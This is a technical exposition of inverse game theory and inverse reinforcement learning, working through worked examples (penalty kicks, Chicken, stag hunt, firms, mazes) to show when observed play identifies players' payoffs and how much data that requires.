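A penalty kick shows how the equations work. The kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right, as seen by the kicker. Let θ₁ be the kicker's benefit from shooting to the side the keeper leaves open, and θ₂ the benefit from shooting left, the kicker's stronger side, wherever the keeper goes. If the kicker shoots left with probability μ, the keeper dives left with probability ν and the temperature is 1, the two equations are

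(1 − 2ν) θ₁ + θ₂ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) and (2μ − 1) θ₁ = log(ν/(1 − ν)).

Suppose the kicker shoots left 55% of the time and the keeper dives left 60% of the time. The keeper's equation becomes 0.1 θ₁ = 0.405, so θ₁ is about 4.1. The kicker's equation then gives θ₂ as about 1.0. If the kicker had no stronger side, both players would choose left exactly half the time for any value of θ₁. The keeper's equation would reduce to 0 = 0, and the observer could not find θ₁. The rank condition therefore depends on how the players play as well as on the number of parameters.

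Players who don't fit the model could produce the same frequencies. The keeper might habitually dive left and the kicker might slightly prefer the left, with neither paying attention to the other. The observer would still calculate θ₁ = 4.1 and conclude that the kicker cares a great deal about where the keeper goes.

With two equations and two unknowns, nothing in the data would reveal the error. Larger games make it easier to detect. If each player has 20 actions and there are eight weights, the observer has 38 equations, and a false model will usually make them inconsistent. Liao and colleagues fit the weights by least squares, which returns an answer even when the equations are inconsistent, so an analyst has to check the size of the residuals.

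### Payoffs that separate into parts

Another restriction is that a player's reward is the sum of one term for the player's own action and another for the opponent's, R(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b). Freihaut and Ramponi study games of this kind. In a one-shot game, g cancels from every comparison between the player's own actions, so averaging over the opponent's play loses no information about those comparisons, and the m − 1 equations determine the m − 1 differences in f. The player's behaviour reveals nothing about g, but if the game is also zero-sum, the opponent's behaviour reveals the differences in g, and the reward is then determined up to a constant. In a Markov game the potential-shaping ambiguity remains, because it is already present with a single agent, which is the special case where the opponent has only one action.

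The drawback of assuming separable payoffs is that each player then always prefers the same action, whatever the opponent does. This describes some situations well, such as two people who each decide whether to accept a loss to benefit the other. But the assumption excludes every game in which players want to match or avoid each other. An observer who applied it to the noisy drivers in Chicken would conclude that each gains 1.24 from swerving, whatever the other driver does. The single-agent reduction leads to the same error when its rewards ignore the opponents' actions.

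Economists often use a milder restriction called additive competition, which is one of several that Liu and Lin consider. A firm's profit may depend on its rivals, but each rival has a separate effect and the effects add up. Five rivals that are each in or out of the market can form 32 combinations, so without the restriction the firm has 32 payoffs for each of its own actions in a given state. Additivity reduces these to six numbers, a baseline and one effect per rival. If all rivals have the same effect, two numbers are enough.

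One pattern of play can't determine even two payoff numbers, such as a firm's profit when alone and its loss per rival. Suppose staying out earns nothing, each of five rivals is present half the time, and the firm's entry rate implies an average profit of 1. The firm might earn 1 regardless of its rivals, or earn 6 alone and lose 2 for each rival present, since 2.5 are present on average. Assuming that rivals' effects are additive reduces the number of further observations needed, provided the assumption is true. If profits collapse only when two particular rivals are both present, an additive model will attribute part of the loss to each and mispredict profits when only one is present.

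### Symmetry and the noisy stag hunt

Symmetry means that the players have the same payoffs with their roles exchanged, so the second player's behaviour provides another observation of the same payoff function. Freihaut and Ramponi's preprint gives an example based on the stag hunt described above, with payoffs of 3, 1 and 0. They write a player's payoff as A when both hunt stag, B for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, C for hunting stag alone and D when both hunt hare.

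The first hunter goes for the stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. They differ because the first hunter's choices are noisier. Each hunter's average payoffs are divided by a temperature before the exponential is taken, and this temperature is 2 for the first hunter and 1 for the second. The observer knows both temperatures and knows that the payoffs are symmetric.

Let x = B − A be a hunter's gain from switching to hare when the partner hunts stag, and y = D − C the gain when the partner hunts hare. The first hunter faces a partner who hunts stag 89% of the time, and the second a partner who does so 78% of the time. Taking logarithms of the observed odds and multiplying by the temperatures gives

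0.89x + 0.11y = −2.53 and 0.78x + 0.22y = −2.09.

The solution is x = −2.97 and y = 1.03. The true values are −3 and 1, which would make the right-hand sides −2.56 and −2.12, and the gap comes from rounding the frequencies to two digits. Each hunter wants to do what the partner does, so the observer has correctly identified a coordination game. The payoffs that would have turned it into a different game no longer fit. (The preprint prints B − A as 3, which is a slip of sign.)

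The payoff levels are still unknown, because adding any amount to both A and B, or to both C and D, does not change x or y. The true payoffs are A = 3 and D = 1, so the hunters do better by hunting stag together. But A = −1, B = −4, C = 0 and D = 1 fit equally well, and would make hunting hare together better. The observer therefore knows that the hunters want to coordinate, but not which of the two outcomes they prefer.

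The result also depends heavily on the assumed temperatures. The partners' frequencies, 89% and 78%, are close together, so the two equations are nearly the same and a small change on the right-hand side of either one changes the solution a lot.

| Assumed temperatures (first hunter, second hunter) | x | y | Inferred game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (correct) | −2.97 | 1.03 | Stag hunt: do what the partner does |
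| 1, 1 | −0.44 | −7.94 | Stag is better whatever the partner does |
| 0.5, 1 | 0.83 | −12.43 | As in Chicken: do the opposite of the partner |

The last row shows an easy mistake, because Freihaut and Ramponi divide payoffs by the noise parameter in their general formula but multiply by it to get the numbers in this example. An observer who assumed that both hunters are equally noisy would get the middle row. That assumption is a common simplification, but *Quantal Response*, a study of noisy choice in large populations, cites experiments on two-by-two games in which players' error rates appeared to differ. If both temperatures are wrong by the same factor, x and y change by that factor and the type of game stays the same.

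The observer can determine both x and y in this example because the hunters share their payoffs but differ in noise, and because the observer knows exactly how they differ. If the hunters had the same temperature and played the same mixture, they would give the same equation twice, and one equation cannot determine both unknowns.

The symmetry assumption may also be false. If the first hunter gains 2.53 from hunting stag whatever the partner does, and the second gains 2.09, neither has a reason to coordinate, yet they would produce the frequencies in the example. An observer who assumed symmetry would attribute the difference between their frequencies to their partners' behaviour and conclude that they were playing a stag hunt.

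### Rules for choosing one candidate

When several payoff functions remain, many methods choose one by a rule. Waugh and colleagues apply the maximum entropy rule to predicted behaviour rather than to payoffs. They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, and consider every distribution of play that gives the players no more to gain by deviating than the observed play does, whatever the weights. They then select the most random of these distributions. This is a good choice for prediction because it minimises the worst-case log loss over all behaviour that meets the condition.

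Suppose a driver has one slow road and two equally fast ones, and travel time is the only feature. If the driver always takes the eastern fast road, the method predicts an even split between the two fast ones. This is a cautious prediction for a new driver or a new town, but it isn't evidence that the original driver was indifferent between them. The calculation also produces numbers that Waugh and colleagues interpret as utilities. Each way a player could deviate has its own set of these numbers, so they do not form one payoff function per player.

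Other methods choose the smallest payoffs that fit, so the answer depends on how they measure size. For the noisy drivers in Chicken, many pairs of d₁ and d₂ satisfy the observer's equation, 0.776 d₁ + 0.224 d₂ = 1.24, and different measures of size can pick different pairs. Minimising the sum of squares is common. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours payoffs that are mostly zero, and Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method with a penalty of this kind.

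| Rule | d₁ (other driver swerves) | d₂ (other driver goes straight) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 1.48 | 0.43 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 1.60 | 0 |
| True payoffs | −1 | 9 |

Both rules lead to the false conclusion that the driver likes to swerve when the other driver swerves, and both leave out almost all of the driver's loss from a crash.

Choosing the smallest costs is reasonable when nobody is trying to discover the players' motives. Yu and colleagues use such a rule to design tolls and subsidies that lead players to a desired outcome, such as avoiding a collision. Any costs that produce the outcome will do, and smaller ones are cheaper to impose.

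Lin and colleagues instead assume that the players have reached a particular type of equilibrium. They consider five types, each with its own inverse problem. Two of these, coordination and adversarial equilibria, lead to opposite accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination equilibrium, every player gets the highest payoff available to them anywhere in the game. In an adversarial equilibrium, a player is never worse off if the opponent does something else.

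Suppose an observer sees two players defect. Under the original payoffs, a defector gets 1 if the other player defects and 5 if the other cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore an adversarial equilibrium, because neither player would be hurt if the other cooperated, but it is not a coordination equilibrium, because neither gets their highest payoff. Subtracting 5 from a player's payoff whenever the other cooperates reverses this. Mutual defection then gives both players their highest payoff, and either would be hurt if the other cooperated. The observed play is the same in both cases, so the equilibrium type the observer assumes determines whether they infer that the players are rivals or partners.

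For Nash and correlated equilibria, Lin and colleagues add a preference for payoffs under which the observed play brings the players' combined total as close as possible to its maximum. This rule suits players who have found an efficient arrangement. But when both players defect, the rule favours payoffs that make defecting best for both over those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off cooperating.

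## What other opponents, equilibria and environments reveal

An observer who does not want to make such assumptions can look for different data. Observing the same players in the same equilibrium for longer only makes the measured frequencies more accurate. To rule out more of the possible payoffs, the observer has to see the player respond to something new, such as another equilibrium, another opponent, a known change in the payoffs, or an environment where actions have different effects.

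### Other equilibria of the same game

Suppose the drivers in Chicken play each of the game's three equilibria for a while, and the observer knows which meetings belong to which equilibrium. As before, d₁ is the row driver's gain from swerving when column swerves, and d₂ the gain when column goes straight. Each equilibrium adds one condition:

- Row swerves while column goes straight, so d₂ ≥ 0.
- Row goes straight while column swerves, so d₁ ≤ 0.
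- Both drivers mix, so 0.9 d₁ + 0.1 d₂ = 0.

Together these give d₁ = −k and d₂ = 9k, where k is zero or any positive number. In the true game k = 1, and every other positive k gives the row driver the same Chicken incentives at a different scale. This rules out the coordination payoffs that fitted the mixed equilibrium, but still allows a driver who is totally indifferent (k = 0). The mixed equilibrium and either pure one would have been enough, because the mixed equilibrium's equation makes d₂ equal to −9d₁, so the sign of one determines the sign of the other. The two pure equilibria alone would give only the signs.

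Observing a second equilibrium is just as useful in the stag hunt. If the hunters settle on stag in one season and hare in another, the observer can rule out candidates A and B, because hunting hare together is not an equilibrium under either.

But the observer cannot make the players switch equilibrium, and some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have only one. The observer also has to keep separate records for each equilibrium, because frequencies averaged across equilibria would be misleading. Even observing all three equilibria of Chicken would not distinguish strategically equivalent games.

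### Other opponents

Observing a player against a second opponent can separate payoffs that a single opponent leaves mixed together. In the earlier example, the player takes action 1 in 73.1% of rounds against an opponent who uses both actions equally often, and three quite different pairs of advantages, Δ₁ and Δ₂, fit that behaviour. If the same player meets an opponent who plays action 1 in 80% of rounds, the log-odds of the player choosing action 1 become 0.8 Δ₁ + 0.2 Δ₂.

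| Δ₁, Δ₂ | What the player wants | Log-odds against 50–50 | Log-odds against 80–20 | Chance of action 1 against 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Action 1, whatever the opponent does | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 4, −2 | To match the opponent | 1 | 2.8 | 94.3% |
| −2, 4 | To differ from the opponent | 1 | −0.8 | 31.0% |

The two opponents give two equations in two unknowns, so the observer can solve for both advantages. If the opponent has n actions, the observer needs n mixtures, none of which is a weighted combination of the others.

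A player who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who does. Against both of these opponents, the player with advantages (1, 1) and the player with (4, −2) would always take action 1. To tell them apart, the observer has to see them face an opponent who plays action 1 less than a third of the time. The second player, who wants to match, then switches to action 2, having been indifferent at exactly a third, where 4 × ⅓ − 2 × ⅔ = 0. The observer can learn the ratio of that player's two advantages from the switching point, but not their size.

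Suitable opponents are hard to find if everyone plays an exact equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the row driver's payoffs determine how often the column driver goes straight. A new column driver with different payoffs would therefore go straight just as often as the old one, and the observer would get the same equation. Different mixtures have to come from noise, from opponents who are out of equilibrium (perhaps because an experimenter has programmed them), or from a change in the row driver's own payoffs.

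Combining observations also requires that the player's own reward stays the same throughout. Liu and Lin explicitly assume that the player's payoffs, discount factor and noise stay fixed between observations, while the rivals' policies, the transition probabilities and any known subsidies may change. Suppose the player above always prefers action 1 by the same margin, but the stakes are 2.8 times as high in the second match. The log-odds rise from 1 to 2.8, exactly as they would for a player who wants to match, so the observer wrongly concludes that this player wants to match. A third opponent who plays action 1 only 20% of the time would distinguish the two cases, because a player who wants to match would have log-odds of −0.8, while one who always prefers action 1 would still have positive log-odds.

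Data from outside the laboratory can violate the assumption in a less obvious way. Economists often treat different regions or periods as if they contained different opponents. Liu and Lin point out that if two regions contain different kinds of firms, average behaviour will differ between them even if each kind of firm behaves the same in both. The observer then seems to have found a new opponent, but the payoffs behind the two measurements differ.

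### Known changes in the payoffs

*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* considers an observer who sees equilibria of several versions of one game. The versions may differ by known changes, such as a tax, and by unknown disturbances that stay within a known bound. The observer does not have to assume a probability distribution for the disturbances or a rule for which equilibrium the players will choose.

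A known change can reveal the scale of the payoffs, which best replies alone never do. Suppose the police fine the row driver 0.5 for going straight. This adds 0.5 to both d₁ and d₂. In the new mixed equilibrium the column driver goes straight 5% of the time instead of 10%, and the observer has two equations:

0.9 d₁ + 0.1 d₂ = 0 and 0.95 d₁ + 0.05 d₂ = −0.5.

The only solution is the true one, d₁ = −1 and d₂ = 9. Total indifference is also ruled out, because an indifferent driver would respond to any fine by always swerving. If the observer knew only that the payoffs had changed a little, not by how much, a game in which every outcome has the same payoff would still fit every equilibrium in the data.

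In another version of the problem, the observer sees each player's average payoff as well as how they play. For example, an analyst might know two competing firms' quarterly revenues, or how long drivers spend in traffic. Each observed equilibrium then gives an equation for the payoffs themselves rather than for differences between them. If there are as many linearly independent equilibria as outcomes in the table, these equations determine every payoff.

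In Chicken, the row driver's average payoffs in different correlated equilibria determine that driver's payoff from each of the four outcomes. In the two pure equilibria, the average is −1 when the row driver swerves and +1 when the row driver goes straight. Now suppose a traffic light signals both drivers to swerve half the time, and otherwise signals one of them, chosen with equal probability, to go straight and the other to swerve. Neither driver would gain by disobeying. The row driver's average is 0, and the +1 and −1 cancel, so the payoff when both swerve must be 0. In the mixed equilibrium, the average is −0.1 and the drivers crash in one meeting out of a hundred. The other outcomes again average out to 0, so the payoff from a crash must be −10.

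The last step can magnify errors. If an unknown disturbance moved the average in the mixed equilibrium by 0.01, the inferred payoff from a crash would move by 1. The paper proves that, in general, the error in the recovered payoffs is at most the size of the disturbances times a factor that grows as the observed equilibria become more alike. The method cannot recover the full payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma, because small disturbances leave mutual defection as the only equilibrium, and the observer learns only the payoffs from that outcome.

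### One agent in several environments

To remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, the observer has to change how actions lead to new states or how much the player cares about the future. Changing the opponents' behaviour does not remove it. Most results on this are for a single agent.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. The first, which they call representational, exists because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change behaviour in any environment. They call the rest experimental, because a well-chosen experiment can remove it. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, that lies on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving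 the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is rewarding too, and the distances indicate how the two rewards compare.

They then ask what an experimenter could learn with complete freedom to design environments. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state it is in. The procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent choose between staying where it is and moving to the partner state. Each choice shows which state of the pair is better. Repeating this with the winners halves the number of candidates each time, until one best state remains. The same method finds the worst state.
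2. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent switches places that state's reward on a scale from the worst state to the best. The experimenter finds it by repeated halving, for all the states at once.

With eight states, three experiments find the best state and three more find the worst. Seven rounds of halving then locate the other rewards to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. A constant reward is still consistent with any behavior, so Amin and Singh guarantee a correct answer only for agents whose reward is not constant.

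Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. Even with the best choice of maze and settings, a method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

### Two environments are often enough

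If the agent's choices are noisy in a known way, two environments can replace this long series of experiments. Cao and colleagues start from their formula for the reward in a single environment, which leaves the value function V free. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own policy and unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, so n states and k actions give nk equations in 2n unknown values.

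At best, the reward can be recovered up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is possible exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2n − 1. Cao and colleagues had given an equivalent condition that is harder to check. Rolland and colleagues randomly generated 100 pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 for every pair.

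The two-state world from earlier also passes the test when the observer adds the version in which the actions swap effects in s1. At temperature 1, the agent stays in s2 84.4% of the time in both worlds. In s1 it moves to s2 66.5% of the time, by choosing "go" in the original world and "stay" in the swapped one. The observer can reason as follows:

- The agent behaves the same way in s2 in both worlds, so the gap in value between s2 and s1 must be the same in both.
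- In s1, the log-odds of "stay" are −0.69 in the original world and +0.69 in the swapped one. They equal the difference in immediate reward between the two actions plus or minus 0.9 times the gap, and the swap reverses the sign of the gap. The immediate rewards must therefore be equal, and 0.9 times the gap must be 0.69.
- In s2, the log-odds of "stay" are 1.69. The gap accounts for 0.69, so staying must bring an immediate reward 1 higher than going.

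The remaining equations show that "go" brings the same reward in both states. The observer has recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the substitute reward that led to the wrong prediction in the swapped world no longer fits. According to the test of Rolland and colleagues, a second discount factor would have been enough in this world, without changing the transitions.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something that evolves entirely on its own, such as the weather, some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are observed. An agent may like sunshine a great deal, but if nothing it does affects the weather, that preference never influences its choices.

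Such rewards often don't matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments also produces optimal behaviour in a new one. They observed agents in a simulated grid under four wind distributions and could not recover the reward. However, the rewards that fitted gave the optimal policy under a wind distribution they had not observed. In a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity changes on its own, the rank was 552 and full recovery required 799, yet they could predict behaviour under much larger productivity shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as the firm's sales, they could recover the weights exactly.

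Watching more agents in the same environment is not equivalent to adding an environment. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool data from many agents with different rewards, such as commuters who differ in how much they mind cost and crowding. If the agents' choice patterns are similar enough in structure, one agent's behaviour helps fill in states that another never visits. But every agent faces the same transitions, so potential shaping remains. Tran and colleagues remove it by assuming that a particular weighted average of each agent's rewards is known in every state.

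### Choosing which environments to observe

The rank test gives only a yes or no, even when two environments barely differ. According to Liu and Lin, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) replace it with a measure based on principal angles. The reward changes that are undetectable in an environment form a subspace, and the principal angles measure how much the subspaces of two environments differ in direction. In the two-state world and its swapped version, both subspaces contain the constant reward change, and the angle between their remaining directions is about 56 degrees. If the actions swapped effects on only one attempt in ten, the rank condition would still hold, but the angle would be 5 degrees, and a small error in the measured frequencies could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

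Villin and colleagues use a related idea to decide where to observe an agent when each demonstration is expensive. The observer chooses from a fixed list of environments. In a robotics laboratory, for example, these could differ in the weight or friction of the objects on a table. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method first observes the agent in every environment on the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the features that the existing data are least informative about.

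They prove that, once the first phase is over, the loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the list shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. Environments outside the list may have a further error that more demonstrations do not reduce, because it comes from reward differences that matter there but that no environment on the list can reveal.

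With 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. These mazes are informative because a noisy agent that wanders at random in an open maze shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. When all the available environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them gave no advantage.

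### Varying opponents and environments together

Both problems arise at once for a player in a Markov game. Liu and Lin work out how much variation is needed to solve them when the discount factor and the distribution of the noise are known. In their setting, the game has M states, the rivals have B possible combinations of actions, and the player's payoff may depend in any way on the state, the player's own action and the rivals' actions.

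One obstacle is potential shaping, which cannot be detected by varying the rivals' behaviour if the transition probabilities stay the same, because the shaping term adjusts to the expected next state for every combination of actions. It leaves M degrees of freedom, one of which is a constant added to the payoffs. Identifying unrestricted payoffs therefore requires at least two sets of transition probabilities.

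The other obstruction comes from averaging over the rivals' actions, and a change in the transitions cannot remove it. Take a firm in a market that is either booming or slack, with one rival that is either active or not. Suppose the firm's payoff includes an extra term that does not depend on what the firm itself does:

| | Rival inactive | Rival active |
|---|---|---|
| **Boom** | −1 | +1 |
| **Slack market** | +1 | −1 |

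If the rival is active half the time in both states, the extra term averages 0 in each. If the rival is active 80% of the time in a boom and 20% of the time in a slack market, the term averages 0.6 in each. Under each policy, the firm expects the same extra amount per period in both states, so the term doesn't affect its choices, whatever the transition probabilities. An observer who has seen only these two rival policies cannot detect the term.

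Counting such terms shows how many rival policies the observer needs. An extra term that ignores the player's own action consists of MB numbers. To stay hidden from one rival policy, it must have the same average in all M states, which imposes M − 1 equations. With E policies, at least MB − (M − 1)E degrees of freedom remain, and the constant is always one of them. The number of rival policies must therefore be at least

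(MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up.

Liu and Lin prove that this many suitable policies, each observed under two suitable sets of transition probabilities, are enough to determine all the payoffs up to a constant. The policies can be very close together, but the estimates then become very imprecise. With ten states and a rival who has five actions, the formula gives six policies.

A numerical check covered the smallest case, in which there are two states and the player and the rival each have two actions. The player has eight unknown payoffs, and each rival policy observed under one set of transition probabilities gives two equations for them.

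| Observations | Rank, out of 8 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Three rival policies, one set of transitions | 6 | A constant and one form of potential shaping |
| Two rival policies, any number of sets of transitions | At most 6 | A constant and at least one hidden average |
| Three rival policies, two sets of transitions | 7 | A constant |

For unrestricted payoffs, then, neither kind of variation can replace the other.

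### Payoffs that ignore the player's own action

These results let an observer learn how much a player gains or loses from the opponent's action alone, which no amount of one-shot play could reveal. The formula reflects this limit, because with a single state M − 1 is zero and no number of rival policies is enough.

With several states, the player's action can affect which state comes next. In that state, the rival may behave differently or the same behaviour may be worth a different amount. Suppose the rival in the example adopts a third policy and is active 80% of the time in both states. The extra term in the firm's payoff now averages +0.6 in a boom and −0.6 in a slack market, so the firm has a new reason to want a boom. If advertising raises the chance of a boom next month by ten percentage points and the discount factor is 0.9, the extra term makes advertising more attractive by about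 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.11. A firm without this term would advertise less often, and the observer can measure the difference.

An observer can therefore find out how much a player cares about the opponent's choices, as long as the player can use the state to influence those choices or their consequences. The weather result of Rolland and colleagues still applies to any part of the state that the players cannot influence. For example, a firm may earn a bonus that depends only on national demand, but if no firm affects that demand, the bonus doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

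### Simpler rival effects need fewer observations

The required number of rival policies grows quickly with the number of rivals, because B counts every combination of their actions. Restrictions on how rivals affect payoffs reduce the required number. Liu and Lin show that K replaces B in the formula if K numbers are enough to describe how the payoff depends on the rivals, for a given state and own action. The formula gives the following for a market with ten states and five rivals, each active or inactive.

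| How rivals affect the firm's payoff | K | Rival policies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| Only through the number of active rivals, each with the same effect | 2 | 3 |
| Each rival has its own effect, and the effects add up | 6 | 7 |
| Own effects plus an effect for each pair | 16 | 18 |
| Without restriction | 32 | 36 |

These figures assume two sets of transition probabilities, but one set can be enough when payoffs are restricted. Potential shaping changes payoffs according to where each combination of actions leads. These changes generally don't fit the simple pattern that the restriction imposes, so most shaped payoffs violate it. Using only one set requires more rival policies. In the additive case, if the firm has two actions, it takes at least 12 policies instead of 7, and Liu and Lin give a construction that works with 13.

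If the rivals do not directly affect the firm's payoff, two rival policies under a single set of transition probabilities are enough. The rivals then matter only because they influence the next state, so a change in their behaviour gives the firm a new environment, as a change in the transitions would for a single agent. The reduction in every row depends on the restriction being true.

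## How much data the identifiable part requires

The counts in the previous section assume that the observer knows every frequency exactly. With a finite record, a payoff that is identifiable in principle can be impossible to measure with useful precision, because the rival's policies that identify it may be almost the same. Liu and Lin give the example of a rival who enters with probability 0.500 in one period, 0.501 in another and 0.502 in a third.

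To see how much data this requires, suppose the player from earlier, who takes action 1 in 73.1% of rounds, ignores the opponent. The observer wants to know Δ₁ − Δ₂, which is 0 for this player and 6 for the one who wants to match. This difference equals the change in the player's log-odds from one opponent to another, divided by the change in how often the opponent plays action 1.

With 10,000 rounds against an opponent who plays action 1 half the time and 10,000 against one who plays it 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11. If the second opponent plays action 1 only 51% of the time, the standard error is about 3.2, and the observer can barely tell a true value of 0 from a true value of 6. Getting the standard error back to 0.11 would take 900 times as many rounds.

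### Estimating the whole feasible set

Barbara and colleagues study how accurately a finite record of play determines the feasible set, even when the data leave many payoffs possible. They consider two players with n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. The players use the same strategies in every round, and the observer sees only their actions.

The error is the Hausdorff distance between the true set of payoff tables and the estimated one. The distance between two tables is the largest difference between matching entries. Each table in either set has some distance to the closest table in the other set, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these. If one set allows a crash payoff anywhere from −1 to 0 and the other from −1 to −0.2, their distance is 0.2, because the nearest match for 0 is −0.2. Both directions are checked because an estimated set that contained every possible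 table would include a perfect match for each true one, even though many of its own tables would be far from anything in the true set.

Chicken, with payoffs rescaled to this range, can illustrate their main difficulty. Suppose the column driver always goes straight, and consider the row driver's payoffs from swerving and going straight.

- If row always swerves, swerving must pay at least as much as going straight.
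- If row goes straight once in a million meetings, both actions must be best replies, so they must pay exactly the same.

A payoff of 1 for swerving and −1 for going straight fits the first case. The closest payoffs that fit the second are 0 and 0, so the two sets are at distance 1. Yet in 10,000 meetings there is only a 1% chance that row goes straight even once, so the two cases nearly always produce identical records. (Barbara and colleagues write the example in losses, which reverses the inequality.)

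More data does not solve the problem, because however long the record is, an action's probability can be small enough for the action to go unobserved. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for some equilibria, no method can guarantee an error below 1 from a finite expected number of observations, in zero-sum games as well as in general. The difficulty comes from assuming that play is an exact equilibrium. Under that assumption, we must infer that a driver who goes straight by accident once in a million meetings doesn't mind crashing.

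### Rates when rare actions are excluded

The problem becomes solvable if the observer can assume that any action a player ever takes has at least some known probability π_min. The number of rounds required is then of the order of

(n + log(1/δ))/ε² + log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)),

where ε is the permitted Hausdorff error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

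The second term is the number of rounds needed to find out which actions the players ever take. An action with probability π_min fails to appear in m rounds with probability (1 − π_min)ᵐ, and setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the term. For π_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is about 300 rounds. The first term is the number of rounds needed to estimate the frequencies of those actions. With ten actions per player and ε = 0.01, it is about 130,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

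The method that achieves this rate counts how often each player takes each action and returns every pair of payoff tables for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. Each player has n² payoffs, but the required sample grows only in proportion to n, because the observer has to estimate frequencies rather than payoffs. Once the observer knows which actions the players use, the error in a player's set of tables is at most four times the total error in the opponent's frequencies.

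A small ε therefore means that the observer knows the set's boundaries accurately, but the set may still be very large, as it is for the pure equilibrium of Chicken.

### Approximate equilibria

Barbara and colleagues also consider players in approximate equilibrium, where neither can gain more than α by deviating. This tolerance removes the jump. A row driver who goes straight with probability π loses π times the difference between the two payoffs, or at most 2π. If π is below α/2, this loss is always within the tolerance, so seeing the rare action rules out no payoffs. An observer who believes the players are in exact equilibrium can still estimate the larger set of payoffs consistent with approximate equilibrium, since it contains the true payoffs.

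A small tolerance is expensive, however. The number of rounds needed is of the order of

(n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α)

when ε is no larger than about 1/√n. For larger ε, their method may need more, because an additional term of √n log(1/δ)/(εα) can dominate. This term comes from actions that the players do take but that never appear in the record. With ten actions, δ = 0.05 and ε = α = 0.01, the main term is 13 million, a hundred times the 130,000 above.

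The factor 1/α arises because the set is sensitive to actions with probabilities near α/2. With α = 0.01, a driver who goes straight 0.5% of the time could have any payoffs that favour swerving. If the driver goes straight 0.55% of the time, the difference between the two payoffs can be at most 1.82 instead of 2. If the gap has to be two standard errors, telling 0.5% from 0.55% takes about 80,000 rounds, whereas telling 50% from 55% takes about 400.

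Barbara and colleagues obtain 1/α, where a cruder proof would give 1/α². They use the fact that a player who loses at most α overall can take very bad actions only rarely, and that the estimated frequency of a rare action has a small absolute error.

These rates describe the hardest games of a given size, so a particular game may need far less data.

### Sample sizes for Markov games

In a Markov game, the observer may also have to learn the transition probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi assume a simulator in which the observer can choose any state and any combination of actions and see what happens next. The observer samples every such pairing of state and actions equally often. In the published version of their paper, the following numbers of samples are sufficient, ignoring constants and logarithms.

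| Observed play | Samples |
|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium, any number of players | γ²R²·S·(A₁ × A₂ × … × A_N) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Noisy choice, two players | γ²R²·S·A₁·A₂ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²Δ⁴) |

Here R is the largest possible reward, S the number of states, Aᵢ the number of actions of player i, and Δ the smallest probability with which either player takes any action in any state. The permitted error ε is measured by the Nash gap rather than the distance between payoffs. With noisy choice, it is measured by the corresponding gap in the game with entropy bonuses.

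With two players, ten states, five actions each, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the first formula gives about 2 million samples. If the players choose noisily and their rarest action has probability 0.1, the second gives about 20 billion. The number of players matters even more, because ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions and twenty have more than a million.

In the first case, the product of the action counts comes entirely from learning the transitions, since the observer has to query the simulator for every combination of actions. Learning the policies takes only one observation of each player in each state, because Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the observer knows the equilibrium is pure. That assumption rules out the rare actions that make the problem unsolvable in Barbara and colleagues' setting. Freihaut and Ramponi also point out that computing an equilibrium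 of a two-player zero-sum game from a simulator requires a number of samples proportional to A₁ × A₂ if the rewards are unavailable during sampling, so the product is not specific to the inverse problem.

The fourth power of Δ is less certain. To isolate the reward for one action of the opponent, the proof divides by that action's true and estimated probabilities, which can multiply the error by 1/Δ². The required sample size grows with the square of this factor, giving 1/Δ⁴. But the guarantee only requires that *some* reward close to the true one fit the estimated play. Adding the same small correction to the player's reward for every action of the opponent would produce such a reward without dividing by the opponent's probabilities. The proof also adds some error factors that an earlier theorem in the paper multiplies, and multiplying them would raise the power. Whatever the correct power,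 rare actions make the problem harder because the logarithm of a small probability is difficult to estimate.

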